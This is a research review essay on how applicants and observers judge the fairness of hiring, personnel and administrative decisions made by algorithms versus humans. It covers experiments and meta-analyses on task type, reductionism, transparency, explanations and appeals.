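The most important rating of procedural fairness is the one taken before people know the outcome. Few people can set aside a result they already know, even if researchers ask them to, but an applicant who is still waiting has no result to react to. If her rating drops after a rejection although she has learned nothing new about the procedure, the drop measures how much the outcome affects her judgement. Two or three direct questions about fairness would be enough to estimate reliability, provided that they are not just rewordings of one another.

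Researchers would also have to give the same questions to applicants whom a human recruiter screened and test for measurement invariance before comparing the two groups. They should first ask a few dozen applicants to explain their answers aloud, to find out whether applicants take "the software" to mean the program or the employer who bought it.

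## Why the same procedure is judged differently when an algorithm runs it

An employer could give the same instructions for scoring applications to either a recruiter or a program. People often judge the procedure differently when they learn that software carried it out, and they draw two opposed inferences. One is that software treats everybody alike and applicants can't charm it, so the procedure does well on Leventhal's rules of consistency and bias suppression. The other is that software turns a person into numbers and misses what matters, so the procedure does badly on his rules of accuracy and representativeness.

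An applicant can believe both. Whether she finds software fairer than a recruiter then depends on how big each difference seems to her and how much she cares about it:

fairness gap = w₁ × (impartiality of software − impartiality of recruiter) + w₂ × (accuracy of software − accuracy of recruiter)

Impartiality and accuracy refer to her perceptions, and the weights w₁ and w₂ are how much each matters to her. The equation leaves out much, including respect, but it helps explain why experiments disagree. Some experiments change the task, which mostly affects how accurate people expect software to be. Others remind people of human prejudice, which affects how impartial they think the recruiter is.

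### What people think the task requires

Lee (2018), in *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, ran an online experiment in September 2016 with 228 American crowd workers. Each read about one of four workplace decisions, made by either a manager or an algorithm. Two of the decisions seemed to need mechanical skills, such as processing data, and two seemed to need human skills, such as intuition. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how fair the decision was to the worker concerned and how much they trusted the manager or algorithm to decide well.

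| Decision | Skills | Fairness: manager | Fairness: algorithm | Trust: manager | Trust: algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning factory maintenance | Mechanical | 6.21 | 5.90 | 5.33 | 5.52 |
| Calling in coffee-shop staff | Mechanical | 3.96 | 3.61 | 3.66 | 3.29 |
| Choosing applicants to interview | Human | 5.78 | 4.20 | 5.37 | 3.55 |
| Evaluating call-centre staff | Human | 6.11 | 3.39 | 5.00 | 2.48 |

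Lee had predicted that algorithms would seem fairer on the human tasks, because these leave more room for a manager's bias, but they seemed less fair. Participants' written reasons suggest why. They presumed that a manager was competent because he held the post, but judged the algorithm by what they thought it could do. They expected it to search for key phrases in a CV, and doubted that it could interpret a tone of voice. On the maintenance task, many said the algorithm was fair because it lacked bias.

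The two mechanical tasks showed no significant differences, but that is weak evidence that people see no difference. With fewer than 30 people in a typical group, the 95% confidence interval for the fairness gap on coffee-shop shifts runs from roughly 0.6 points in the algorithm's favour to 1.3 points in the manager's. Participants rated both poorly on that task, largely because they disliked the short notice.

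Other research also finds that the task matters. Nagtegaal's study of public employees, described in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022), found that people thought human decisions fairer for complex tasks that are hard to quantify, and algorithmic decisions fairer for simple ones. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) is a meta-analysis that, according to MIT Sloan, covers more than 160 studies and 80,000 participants. Jackson Lu, one of its authors, explains in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people prefer AI only if they think it more capable than a human and see no need for personal treatment. Many applicants would say that hiring needs personal treatment, however capable the software is.

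Even within one kind of decision, people's trust in an algorithm can depend on the details of the case. In *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms*, Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues (2022) asked 608 Americans to imagine divorcing by mutual agreement, with either an experienced judge or a fully automated system handling the case. Participants trusted the human judge more, at 6.64 against 5.71 on a nine-point scale. A second experiment with 1,214 people gave almost the same result (6.58 against 5.65). In both experiments, the averages were about half a standard deviation apart (Cohen's d of about 0.53). Trust in the algorithm was lower still when the case had emotional complications, such as a partner's mental health problems. Technical complications, such as a mortgage and an inheritance, did not significantly reduce it.

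The trust score was an average of four ratings: fair, unbiased, trustworthy and predictable. A participant who thought the algorithm predictable but unfair would have scored near the middle, so the two opposed inferences could partly cancel out. Because the score includes fairness, it also cannot show whether fairness leads to trust. The gap was much larger when Yalcin and colleagues asked participants how likely they were to submit the case to the court (8.39 for the human judge and 5.61 for the algorithm, out of 11, d = 1.0). Participants expected the algorithm to be faster and cheaper but still preferred the human judge.

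### Being reduced to a number

Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, call the objection to algorithms "reductionism". They argue that people expect an algorithm to consider only what it can count (quantification) and then to miss how the facts about a person fit together (decontextualisation), so they conclude that the decision rests on poorer information.

In one of their five studies, 199 crowd workers read about a company that was promoting or laying off half its staff, with either managers or an algorithm choosing whom. They rated the algorithm as less fair than the managers (4.21 against 4.92 out of 7, d = 0.50). The gap did not differ significantly between promotions and layoffs, so it was not simply a reaction to bad news. Participants objected to the kind of information the algorithm used. They thought it considered more factors than the managers did,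 about 7.5 against 6.0, but gave less weight to qualities such as leadership and attitude.

The objection persisted even when employees could explain themselves. Newman and colleagues described a performance review to 197 students in which employees recorded videos about their achievements and the obstacles they had faced. A manager or an algorithm then evaluated the videos along with sales figures and other data. Students rated the algorithm as less fair (3.87 against 4.35, d = 0.39) and were more inclined to agree that the review would "just reduce me to a number".

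A larger experiment separated the effect of quantification from that of using an algorithm. Newman and colleagues told 1,654 employees of a private university about a new way of deciding on promotions, layoffs and pay. They varied at random whether an algorithm or a human resources team decided, and whether the description emphasised countable factors, such as hours worked, or qualities, such as potential for growth. Emphasising countable factors lowered perceived fairness whether the algorithm or the team decided (d = 0.18), and using an algorithm lowered it a little as well (d = 0.11). The two effects were additive, so employees thought even an algorithm that considered leadership and potential was less fair than a team that did the same. Perhaps they did not believe that software could assess such qualities, but they may also have objected to something other than reductionism, such as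 a lack of respect.

The evidence for the psychological explanation is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself. Newman and colleagues used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate belief, and found that beliefs about neglected qualities could account for part of the gap. But the same participants reported their beliefs and fairness ratings in one sitting, and measuring both in the same way could explain part of the connection (common method variance). In the promotions and layoffs study, two of the four fairness items concerned the decision and its outcome, so the score covers distributive as well as procedural fairness.

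### When people expect prejudice

People do see software as impartial. Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed*, asked 118 people to compare two employers, one where a manager chose among applicants and one that used AI. On a scale from −10 (the human is more impartial) to +10 (the AI is), the average answer was 4.18. Even so, 76.7% wanted the human to decide about them, and on average they thought the human gave them a better chance of getting the job. One wrote that the machine "doesn't take into account my charm". People may approve of an impartial procedure for others but still hope for an exception for themselves.

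The preference changed when the researchers told participants that the human was biased. In a second study, 369 people chose between a biased human and an impartial program to make decisions about hiring, layoffs, university admission and loans. When the human's bias favoured them, 63% chose the human, compared with 19% when it went against them. This looks like a demand for a fair procedure, but participants could also have picked whichever decider was more likely to decide in their favour, an effect of outcome favourability.

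The most informative result comes from a group who knew that the human was biased but not in which direction. They had no obvious way to improve their chances, and 63% chose the program. Some may have valued its impartiality, while others may have wanted to avoid risk. The researchers also told everyone that the program ignored characteristics such as gender and age. Real applicants have no such assurance, and Mobley disputes that Workday's software treats people impartially.

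A subtler hint of prejudice weakened the preference for human interviewers but did not reverse it. Claudy and colleagues asked 318 people to imagine applying for a job as a retail manager whom others in the industry either respected or looked down on. In the respected group, 19.3% chose an AI interviewer, compared with 41.4% in the disrespected group.

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe a similar pattern in a traffic policing experiment by Miller and Keiser (2021), in which Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture suggesting that the local force employed too few Black officers. Newman and colleagues, by contrast, found that neither gender nor ethnicity changed the fairness gap in their studies of personnel decisions, but nothing in their scenarios suggested that the managers were prejudiced. Belonging to a group that often faces prejudice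 may matter less than having a reason to expect it from a particular decision-maker.

### The average gap and how much it varies

*A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2026) combined 365 effect sizes from 73 samples in 53 studies, with 24,578 participants. Every study compared an algorithm with a human. *Four essays on reactions to algorithmic decision-making and their boundary conditions* (Moritz, 2025) reports the full results. Each effect is a correlation between the decider (0 for a human, 1 for an algorithm) and people's ratings, so a negative number means that people rated the algorithm lower.

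| Reaction | Samples | Participants | Pooled correlation | 95% confidence interval | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 33 | 14,109 | −.13 | −.21 to −.05 | −0.26 |
| Procedural justice | 26 | 6,191 | −.14 | −.20 to −.07 | −0.28 |
| Interactional justice | 12 | 2,993 | −.21 | −.32 to −.11 | −0.43 |
| Trust | 21 | 5,619 | −.20 | −.31 to −.09 | −0.41 |
| Trustworthiness | 5 | 1,069 | −.13 | −.25 to −.01 | −0.26 |

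Moritz counts ratings of particular rules as justice and overall judgements as fairness. Both show a modest gap in favour of humans. The gap for procedural justice may be slightly exaggerated, because there were signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished. Correcting for this reduced the gap to −.11. The gap for trust looks larger than the one for fairness, but the intervals overlap and the figures come from different sets of studies, so this is not good evidence that an algorithm damages trust more than fairness.

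The averages conceal a great deal of variation. Many studies contributed several results, so Moritz used a three-level model, in which result i from study j is

yᵢⱼ = β₀ + uᵢⱼ + vⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here β₀ is the average effect, u is real variation between results within a study, v is real variation between studies and e is sampling error. For fairness, the standard deviations of u and v are .16 and .17, which combine to

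√(.16² + .17²) ≈ .23

This spread is larger than the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve around −.13, about 95% of them lie between −.59 and +.33, and nearly three in ten favour the algorithm. For trust, the same calculation gives about one in five. An employer who knew only that people find algorithms less fair on average would therefore often be wrong about a particular case.

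Moritz looked for conditions that explain the variation, using all reactions together because there were too few studies of fairness or trust alone. The correlation was −.16 when an algorithm decided by itself and −.04 when it supported a human. It was −.14 when people were subject to the decisions and −.04 when they worked with the system. Both differences were statistically significant (p = .03), but Moritz ran fifteen such tests, and about one would probably come out significant by chance, so these two results are suggestive at best.

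Applicants (−.14) and employees (−.13) appeared to react more negatively than human resources professionals (−.07), but this difference was not significant, and only nine samples involved professionals. Reactions also did not differ significantly between algorithms used for interviews, screening and career development. This is consistent with Lee's findings. Lee counted even choosing applicants from their CVs as a human task, so a meta-analysis limited to personnel decisions includes few tasks that people would gladly leave to a machine.

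### How much of the work a human does

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach tested human involvement more closely, using short descriptions of three government decisions: where to send police, which students to admit to a school, and where to settle refugees. They randomly assigned participants to one of four procedures:

- a human decides without an algorithm;
- a human always makes an assessment of the case as well as seeing the algorithm's;
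- a human has the final say but usually relies on the algorithm's assessment alone;
- an algorithm decides and no human can overrule it.

Participants rated the procedures without learning the outcome of any case. They thought it fairest when a human always made a separate assessment alongside the algorithm's, and least fair when the algorithm decided alone. They saw little difference between a human who did all the work and one who left most of it to the algorithm. Beliefs about accuracy partly explained these ratings. The ranking was similar in all three settings, but people rated the policing procedures as less fair overall, especially when humans made the decisions, which is consistent with worry about prejudiced officers.

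These results suggest that many people want both the information an algorithm provides and the judgement of a person. Newman and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about combining the two. In their study of staff bonuses, 189 crowd workers thought a human resources team working without an algorithm was the fairest option. Letting the team consult an algorithm did little to reduce perceived fairness. But when an algorithm set the bonuses and the team could adjust them by up to 10%, participants thought the process was about as unfair as one with no human involved. Overall, they rated human-led procedures as fairer than algorithm-led ones (d = 0.47).

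The amount of power left to the human may explain the difference. An official who usually follows the algorithm but can overrule it completely has more power than a team that can change a bonus by only 10%. *Who should be first?* also suggests that power matters. Participants in its experiments thought a selection process was less fair when a human ran the first round and AI made the final choice than when the order was reversed, because they felt that the AI had more power than its abilities justified. Applicants may also value a human decider for reasons that concern voice and review rather than ability.

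### Whether the gap lasts once people are used to algorithms

Participants in most of these studies only imagined a decision. Only three of the 53 studies in the meta-analysis were field experiments, and Moritz acknowledges that the results depend on how well participants can picture being judged by an algorithm. The gap may be smaller when the decision seems real. In Newman and colleagues' research, it was d = 0.50 among crowd workers reading about a fictional company, but 0.11 among university employees, who knew that changes to personnel practices were coming. But those employees were also just reading about a proposal, which nobody used to decide their pay.

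Newman and colleagues came closer to a real decision by telling 213 students that they were about to record a job interview, which either an algorithm or a professional would score. The best candidates would supposedly be shortlisted for real jobs. The students rated the procedure before learning that they would not be recorded. Overall, ratings of the algorithm and the human did not differ significantly. A gap appeared only among students who had read a list of what the evaluator would look for, such as past accomplishments and tone of voice. The list made the human seem fairer but did not improve ratings of the algorithm, so the two ended up half a standard deviation apart. With roughly 50 students in each group, the study could easily have missed a small gap among those who did not see the list. Still, it suggests that the gap depends partly on what people are told. Individualised reasons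 might narrow it by showing applicants that the software considered their own circumstances.

Familiarity could also reduce the gap. When Lee ran the 2016 experiment, participants needed a definition of an algorithm before they began. In Newman and colleagues' study of promotions and layoffs, people rated how typical each process was on a scale from 0 to 100, giving the algorithm 38 and the managers 67. Those who thought a process was typical also tended to think it was fair (r = .42). If that is because people accept what they are used to, software will seem fairer as more employers use it, even if it doesn't improve.

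The best evidence of a change over time comes from consumers. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, analysed 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people over two decades. The average aversion to AI was small (d = −0.21) and had fallen almost to zero in the most recent years. Judgements of performance and competence improved the most, and more realistic studies found smaller effects. But consumers are not decision subjects, and Moritz did not test whether the year of a study mattered, so it is unclear whether reactions to personnel decisions have changed in the same way. One field experiment found no difference between human and AI deciders, which suggests that these reactions may have changed too, but we do not know how far people were reacting to the outcome.

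Familiarity may affect the two inferences differently. Someone who regularly uses software that can summarise a long document is less likely to believe that it can only search a CV for key phrases, so worries about accuracy should fade. Worries about respect may last longer, since the largest pooled gap in the meta-analysis was for interactional justice and a more accurate score would not make a rejection more courteous. People could also lose faith in the impartiality of software as they hear about lawsuits like Mobley's.

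Researchers could find out by repeating Lee's experiment with the same wording and adding separate questions about accuracy, impartiality and respect. If the fairness gap for hiring has shrunk since 2016 and people now expect software to be more accurate, reductionism was probably a belief about what older software could do. If they now think software is accurate but still consider it unfair, better software is unlikely to close the gap.

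## What people are told about the procedure

Applicants rarely know how an employer chooses whom to interview, so they guess. Information about the procedure lets them check their guesses, and what they learn may reassure or displease them. In Newman and colleagues' study of supposed job interviews, a list of what the evaluator would look for made a human evaluator seem fairer but did not help an algorithm. A simple equation shows how openness could have such different effects:

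new judgement = old judgement + attention × (how fair the disclosed procedure seems − old judgement)

Attention runs from 0, when a person ignores the information, to 1, when she relies on it entirely. Suppose three applicants each guess that a screening program's fairness is 4 out of 7. The first learns that it scores only the qualifications in the job advertisement, which she would rate 6. With attention at 0.5, her rating rises to 5. The second learns that it scores tone of voice, which he would rate 2, and with the same attention his rating falls to 3. The third never reads the notice and stays at 4. The average is still 4, so a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that transparency made no difference.

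An employer can disclose three kinds of information. The first is the rules and inputs that apply to everybody, such as the fact that the software compares qualifications and experience. The second is the reason for a particular decision, for example that the software rejected a nurse because she had never worked in intensive care. The third is the raw data behind that decision, such as the points she got for each line of her CV. Researchers call all three "transparency", which partly explains why their results seem to conflict.

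### Rules and inputs

Morse, Teodorescu and Bart (2024), in *Perceptions of algorithmic criteria*, a working paper from the Brookings Institution, asked 575 full-time workers in the United States to imagine looking for a job at a company with a hiring algorithm. A control group read nothing about any effort to make the algorithm fair. The others each read about one of three criteria from computer science:

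- Fairness through unawareness means that the algorithm gets no data on characteristics such as race, gender or age.
- Demographic parity means that it selects the same share of each group: P(selected | group A) = P(selected | group B).
- Equal opportunity means that it selects the same share of the suitable applicants in each group: P(selected | suitable, group A) = P(selected | suitable, group B).

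In earlier theoretical work, Morse and colleagues had ranked unawareness (ignoring demographics) as the weakest signal of a fair procedure and equal opportunity as the strongest. They reasoned that people worry about bias in hiring and would therefore favour criteria that remove barriers for disadvantaged groups. But the workers saw only the algorithm that ignored demographics as procedurally fairer than the one in the control group, and it also made them keener to apply to the company.

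This may be because unawareness is easy to picture. It is like a recruiter reading applications with the names covered, which people can compare with their ordinary idea of impartiality. The other two criteria are statistical properties of the results, and demographic parity may sound like a quota. People can approve of blindness to demographics whether or not it removes bias.

Bart told Northeastern Global News (2024) that women and non-binary people accounted for most of the effect, which was not significant among men. This is weak evidence that the effect differs by gender. If half the participants were men, each condition had only about 70 men, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect among them.

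Disclosing inputs does not always help. Ochmann, Michels and colleagues (2024), in *Perceived algorithmic fairness*, invited 801 people in the United Kingdom to apply for a pool of well-paid market research participants. The applicants, who already earned money from online surveys, believed the pool existed. Each learned that either an algorithm or a staff member would assess the application, and then received a randomly assigned acceptance or rejection. Some of those assessed by the algorithm also read a short explanation of how it worked, while others dealt with a human-like version called Emily, which had a woman's photograph and sent chat messages with emojis and deliberate typing errors.

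The table shows how much each feature changed the ratings of rejected applicants, on a seven-point scale, compared with a plain algorithm.

| Kind of fairness | Explanation | Human-like design |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural | +0.21 | −0.25 |
| Distributive | +0.04 | −0.07 |
| Interpersonal | +0.24 | +0.84 |
| Informational | +0.48 | +0.36 |

The explanation significantly raised only informational fairness. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on procedural fairness runs from about −0.06 to 0.48, so a small benefit is possible. But applicants mostly seem to have appreciated the information without thinking much better of the procedure. Ochmann and colleagues suggest that applicants may have needed more detail.

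The content of the explanation could also be the reason. Applicants read that the algorithm would review their demographic characteristics and mindset, and use data on earlier successful applicants. The workers in Morse and colleagues' study preferred an algorithm to ignore demographics. Some applicants may have welcomed the openness but disliked what they learned, which would leave the average almost unchanged. Researchers could test this by giving equally detailed explanations of two algorithms, only one of which uses demographics.

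The human-like design made rejected applicants feel more respected and better informed, but it slightly lowered ratings of procedural fairness, an effect that was only marginally significant (p < .1). Emily's friendliness gave applicants no reason to think the procedure was fairer. An employer who asked only about general satisfaction could mistake applicants' feeling of being treated well for a belief that the procedure was fair. Neither feature affected fairness ratings as much as the outcome did, since acceptance raised them by about 1.3 points.

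More detail can also make people's reactions worse. Pomrehn and Wehner, in *Employee Affective Reactions to Algorithmic Management* (2025), gave 354 employees in Germany a description of a manager or an algorithm that assigned work, allocated training or evaluated performance. Some descriptions specified the data used, such as speech rate, voice intensity and eye movements. Participants then rated their opportunity to perform, one of Gilliland's rules for fair selection, on a five-point scale.

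The extra detail lowered this rating by 0.47 points when a manager decided, but by only about 0.08 points when an algorithm decided. The analysis assumed that detail had the same effect in all three tasks, so it does not show whether detail lowered the rating more in some tasks than in others.

One explanation is that employees already expected an algorithm to collect such data but were surprised that a manager would. In the equation, the details would then be worse than their assumptions about the manager but about as bad as their assumptions about the algorithm. Pomrehn and Wehner suggest instead that employees might like learning how the algorithm works but also feel that it invades their privacy, and that these reactions cancel out. However, extra detail did not significantly increase privacy concerns, which is some evidence against this explanation.

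### Reasons for one decision

European data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of some automated decisions, but many kinds of explanation could meet that description. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) compared four of them in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*.

| Style | What a person learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input influence | How much each fact counted for or against her | Her existing debts counted heavily against a loan |
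| Sensitivity | What would have changed the result | She would have got the loan with £2,000 more income |
| Case-based | What happened in a similar case | A driver much like her later had an accident |
| Demographic | How people in the same categories fared | The bank froze the accounts of 1.5% of women |

In an online experiment, 325 people read about algorithmic decisions that went against customers and employees, such as refusing a loan or promotion. Each participant saw twelve cases, all with the same style of explanation or all with none. The style made little difference. It affected ratings of the process only for loans, where the effect was barely significant (p = .046), but it also affected whether people thought the algorithm had considered appropriate factors.

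Binns and colleagues then showed 65 other people one customer whom four lenders or four insurers had turned down, each explaining its decision in a different style. This time the style affected how fair the process seemed, for both loans and insurance. Case-based explanations seemed least fair, especially compared with sensitivity explanations. The researchers suggest that people notice the differences when they see several styles, but get used to a style they see repeatedly and focus on the facts of each case.

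Interviews with 19 people help explain these preferences. One participant approved of a lender that refused a loan but said what would have changed the decision, because it would "reject him, but give him alternatives". The same participant objected to a case-based explanation because one employee's poor performance did not mean that another would perform badly. Another participant said that an explanation based on statistics was "reducing a human being to a percentage", which is close to the objection that Newman and colleagues call reductionism. These participants understood from the explanations how the algorithm worked, and they disliked it.

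The ratings also show that understanding a decision is different from approving of it. Understanding the process correlated only 0.40 with thinking it fair, while thinking it fair correlated 0.69 with thinking that the person deserved the outcome.

Most applicants receive a single explanation, so the first experiment is closer to their situation. The second is more relevant to someone who applies to several lenders in a week. Neither experiment shows whether giving an explanation is better than giving none, because the reported tests compare the four styles only with one another.

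Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, did make that comparison. They showed 4,250 people in Germany three official letters, which refused an asylum seeker's request to move closer to his sister, a mother's request for a place at a bilingual daycare centre, and a student's application to a master's programme. For each participant, the letters were either all signed by an official named Meyer or all said that the decision was fully automated. The researchers also varied the reasons given. The most detailed letters set out the general rule and how it applied to the case, either by giving the cause (the student had only 8 credit points in a required subject) or by describing what would have changed the result (10 credit points would have been enough).

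The researchers measured procedural fairness by asking participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how appropriately the authority had treated the person. The last row of the table averages the two kinds of individual reason.

| Reasons in the letter | Human decision | Automated decision | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.22 | 2.65 | 0.57 |
| A mention of the "applicable regulations" | 3.64 | 2.90 | 0.74 |
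| The general rule | 3.69 | 3.15 | 0.54 |
| The rule and how it applied to the case | 4.11 | 3.85 | 0.26 |

Giving individual reasons instead of none raised the rating by about 0.9 points for human decisions and 1.2 points for automated ones, which reduced the gap between the two by more than half. When Henning and Langenbach averaged the ratings of treatment and outcome, they found no significant gap left for the student or the asylum seeker, but one remained for the mother.

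A likely explanation is that individual reasons ease the worry about reductionism. A letter from Meyer already suggests that somebody read the file, so there is less of a false impression for the reasons to correct. This is only an interpretation, because Henning and Langenbach did not predict the difference or ask participants what they had assumed. If it is right, part of the preference for human deciders comes from guesses that an employer or public authority could correct.

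Even mentioning "applicable regulations" raised the ratings, although it gave people nothing they could check. People may have seen it as polite, or as a sign that the decision was not arbitrary. The equation leaves out this effect because it includes only people's responses to what they learn about the procedure.

The details of each letter also mattered. When an official signed the student's letter, the empty mention of regulations did as well as individual reasons and better than the general rule alone. That rule was much longer than the ones in the other letters and cited a paragraph of the admission regulations, so it may have been hard to read. In the daycare letter, people responded better to the cause (the centres were full) than to being told that the mother could have had a place if she had considered centres further away. They knew that she wanted one within walking distance, so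 the second explanation may have sounded as if the authority was blaming her. People probably welcome information about what would have changed a decision more when they could reasonably have made the change.

The participants were observers with nothing at stake, and the measure does not separate the procedure from the result. Ratings of treatment correlated at .88 with ratings of the decision itself, and both rose when the letter gave individual reasons. Those reasons showed that the authority had applied a clear rule correctly, so participants may simply have thought the refusal was more justified. Much machine-learning software has no such rule that a letter could quote, and the real reasons for its decisions may be harder to defend than a missing credit point. German administrative law exempts some automated decisions from the usual duty to give reasons, although in this experiment reasons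 helped most when the decision was automated.

### Raw data

Events in a university class inspired the field experiment in Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016). Some students had noticed that their teaching assistant marked more harshly than other teaching assistants. The instructor's promise to correct the grades statistically calmed the students, but they became upset again when they saw the original and corrected grades side by side.

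Kizilcec tested whether this would happen in an online course where students marked one another's essays. An algorithm combined the marks and adjusted them for harsh, generous or inaccurate markers. Each of the 103 students in the analysis also marked their own essay, which showed what grade they expected. Kizilcec counted students as disappointed if their grade was more than two points below their own mark. The researcher randomly assigned students to one of three levels of transparency:

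- Low: 39 students saw their grade and read that it came from their peers.
- Medium: 34 students also read that a statistical procedure had adjusted the grade for their peers' bias and accuracy.
- High: 30 students read the same explanation and saw each peer's mark and how the algorithm had adjusted it.

Students then answered four questions, which Kizilcec averaged into a trust score from 0 to 6.

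| Transparency | Disappointed students | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Medium | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| High | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Among students given little information, those who were disappointed trusted the system much less than the others did (d = 1.01). There was no such gap among students who read only the explanation, but there was one among those who also saw the raw marks (d = 1.08). The effect of disappointment differed significantly between the three levels of transparency (p = .035). Transparency made no significant difference to trust when averaged over all students (p = .42), so a researcher who had not asked what grade students expected would have missed the pattern.

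This evidence is valuable because the grades were real and counted towards a certificate, but the groups were small. The reported statistics imply that only about 20 students in the low group and 15 in the high group were disappointed. If half the medium group was also disappointed, the 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 1.5 for the benefit of the explanation (0.70 points), and from about 0.1 to 1.8 for the harm from adding raw marks (0.95 points). The gap also closed partly because students who were not disappointed trusted the system less after reading the explanation (3.70 against 4.18), although that difference may be due to chance.

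The trust score also combines one question about how fair the grading process was with others about accuracy, trust in peers to grade fairly, and how well students understood the calculation. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the explanation made the procedure seem fairer and whether that in turn produced trust. The explanation was not neutral either, since it presented the algorithm as a remedy for biased marking. Kizilcec acknowledges that this may have been necessary for the explanation to work.

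Kizilcec suggests two reasons why the raw marks did harm. They may have confused students, who reported understanding the system less well at the high level than at the medium one, and they may have drawn attention back to the disappointing grade. A third possibility is that students saw that one classmate had given their essay a high mark and another a low one, and reasonably doubted the markers, even if the algorithm handled the disagreement sensibly.

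Kizilcec describes the results as initial evidence that trust is highest at a moderate level of transparency. But the three levels differed in the kind of information as well as the amount, so the results do not show that a longer explanation of the procedure would also have reduced trust.

### When information helps

The mixed results make more sense if the effect of information depends on what people had assumed. An employer could therefore ask applicants how they think the software works before deciding what to publish. If many wrongly believe that it considers age, telling them that it does not should make it seem fairer. If few suspect that it analyses their voices, disclosing this will probably make it seem less fair. In that case, changing the procedure may be the only honest way to improve their opinion.

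People also need a reason to pay attention. Lindermayr and colleagues hypothesise that how carefully people think about a system's fairness depends on their motivation, mental capacity and how relevant the judgement seems to them. That would explain why information mattered to Kizilcec's disappointed students, and why Binns and colleagues' participants responded to the style of explanation mainly when they could compare several. If so, rejected applicants should also respond more to explanations than successful ones. Ochmann and colleagues estimated that explanations had an effect on procedural fairness of 0.21 points after a rejection and about zero after an acceptance, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

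Paying attention to information does little good if people cannot connect it with the decision. The individual reasons in Henning and Langenbach's study took one or two sentences and explained why the authority had refused that person. The raw marks in Kizilcec's study were just as specific to the student, but she had to work out for herself what the adjustments meant. A rejected applicant who receives forty scores may learn less than one who is told that the job required a licence she did not have.

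Results also depend on the questionnaire. Giving people an explanation almost automatically improves their answers to questions about whether anyone explained the decision. A general fairness score that includes those questions can therefore rise even when people's opinions of the procedure itself have hardly changed.

Finally, people bring attitudes that a short explanation may not change. Mirbabaie and colleagues, in *Transparency Fallacy* (2025), gave 234 workers on digital labour platforms different amounts and kinds of information about the algorithms that managed them. The information influenced how fairly they thought rewards were distributed. But workers' trust in computers and interest in technology also predicted how fair they found the system, regardless of how much they were told.

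## Voice, appeal and human review

An applicant who learns why software rejected her may still be unable to do anything about it. An employer could let her add information before the decision (which psychologists call voice) or ask for another decision afterwards (an appeal). It could also let her choose a human assessor from the start, or leave the final decision to a person in every case. All of these take time and money, so it matters whether they make a procedure seem fairer, and why.

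One explanation for why people want a say in an appeal is that it lets them correct errors (Thibaut and Walker's control account). If the software has confused an applicant with somebody else, she can point this out and get her interview. The other is that a hearing shows respect (Lind and Tyler's standing account). If somebody rereads her application, she may feel that the employer takes her seriously even if the answer is still no.

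### What would separate the two explanations

Suppose a system wrongly rejects a share e of qualified applicants. For a qualified applicant, one can write

value of an appeal = e × r × B + s

where r is the chance that an appeal reverses a wrongful rejection, B is how much she values the interview she would otherwise lose, and s is what being heard is worth to her whatever happens. If she cares only about correction, s is zero. An appeal is then worth three times as much to her when the system wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants as when it rejects 10%. If she cares only about respect, an appeal is worth the same in both cases. If she cares about both, its value rises with the error rate but less than threefold.

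This prediction assumes that r stays the same. An applicant might suspect that an employer who tolerates many errors also handles appeals carelessly. If she put r at 0.6 for the system with 10% errors and 0.2 for the one with 30%, e × r would be 0.06 for both, and she would value the two appeals equally even if she cared only about correction.

### Letting people change the result

Lee and colleagues studied outcome control in a laboratory in 2019, with 71 people in 23 groups. Each group divided snacks, such as crisps and chocolate bars, which the participants kept. Participants spread points across the items to show how much they wanted each one. An algorithm from the website Spliddit then chose the allocation with the largest product of everyone's points for the items they received. This usually favours an even split, since 50 × 50 is more than 80 × 20, but not always, since 60 × 50 is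 more than 52 × 52.

Participants rated the fairness of their own share and of the group's result three times, on a scale from 1 to 7. They first did so after seeing the allocation, then after reading the algorithm's rules and seeing everyone's points and items, and finally after trying out other allocations and discussing as a group whether to change anything. The table separates participants by their first rating. The rows for everyone are averages weighted by the number of people.

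| What participants rated | First rating | People | At first | After the explanation | After the chance to change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own share | Fair | 44 | 6.50 | 5.89 | 6.48 |
| Own share | Less fair | 27 | 3.56 | 4.04 | 5.22 |
| Own share | Everyone | 71 | 5.38 | 5.19 | 6.00 |
| Group's result | Fair | 28 | 6.36 | 6.14 | 6.36 |
| Group's result | Less fair | 43 | 3.77 | 4.32 | 5.63 |
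| Group's result | Everyone | 71 | 4.79 | 5.04 | 5.92 |

The explanation had mixed effects. Some participants were reassured to see that the points came out evenly, or that another person really wanted the items he got. Others had been content with their own share until they saw that someone else had received far fewer points. In interviews, participants said the rules alone did not make them trust the algorithm or think its results fair. The interviews are the only evidence on this, because participants did not rate the results between reading the rules and seeing the table.

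The chance to change the allocation raised the average ratings by 0.8 to 0.9 points, although only 22% of the groups changed anything. Lee and colleagues report that the other groups also came to see their allocation as fair. Seventeen participants said that trying alternatives had persuaded them that the algorithm's result might be the best available. This fits the error-correction account, because they had looked for a mistake and found none. Twenty-six valued being acknowledged in the discussion, which fits the respect account. Every group had both experiences, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more.

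The study also lacked a comparison group. All participants went through the same stages in the same order, and ratings might have risen after any friendly conversation. People who give an extreme rating at first tend to give a more moderate one later. This could explain part of the change among participants who were initially dissatisfied, but not the rise in the overall averages. The questions were about the fairness of the result, so they measured distributive fairness.

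People who had control did not always feel free to use it. Eleven participants found it hard to go against the algorithm's numbers. In one group, a participant wanted to give an item to somebody who valued it more, but a third person pointed out that this would lower the giver's score, and the group did not change the allocation.

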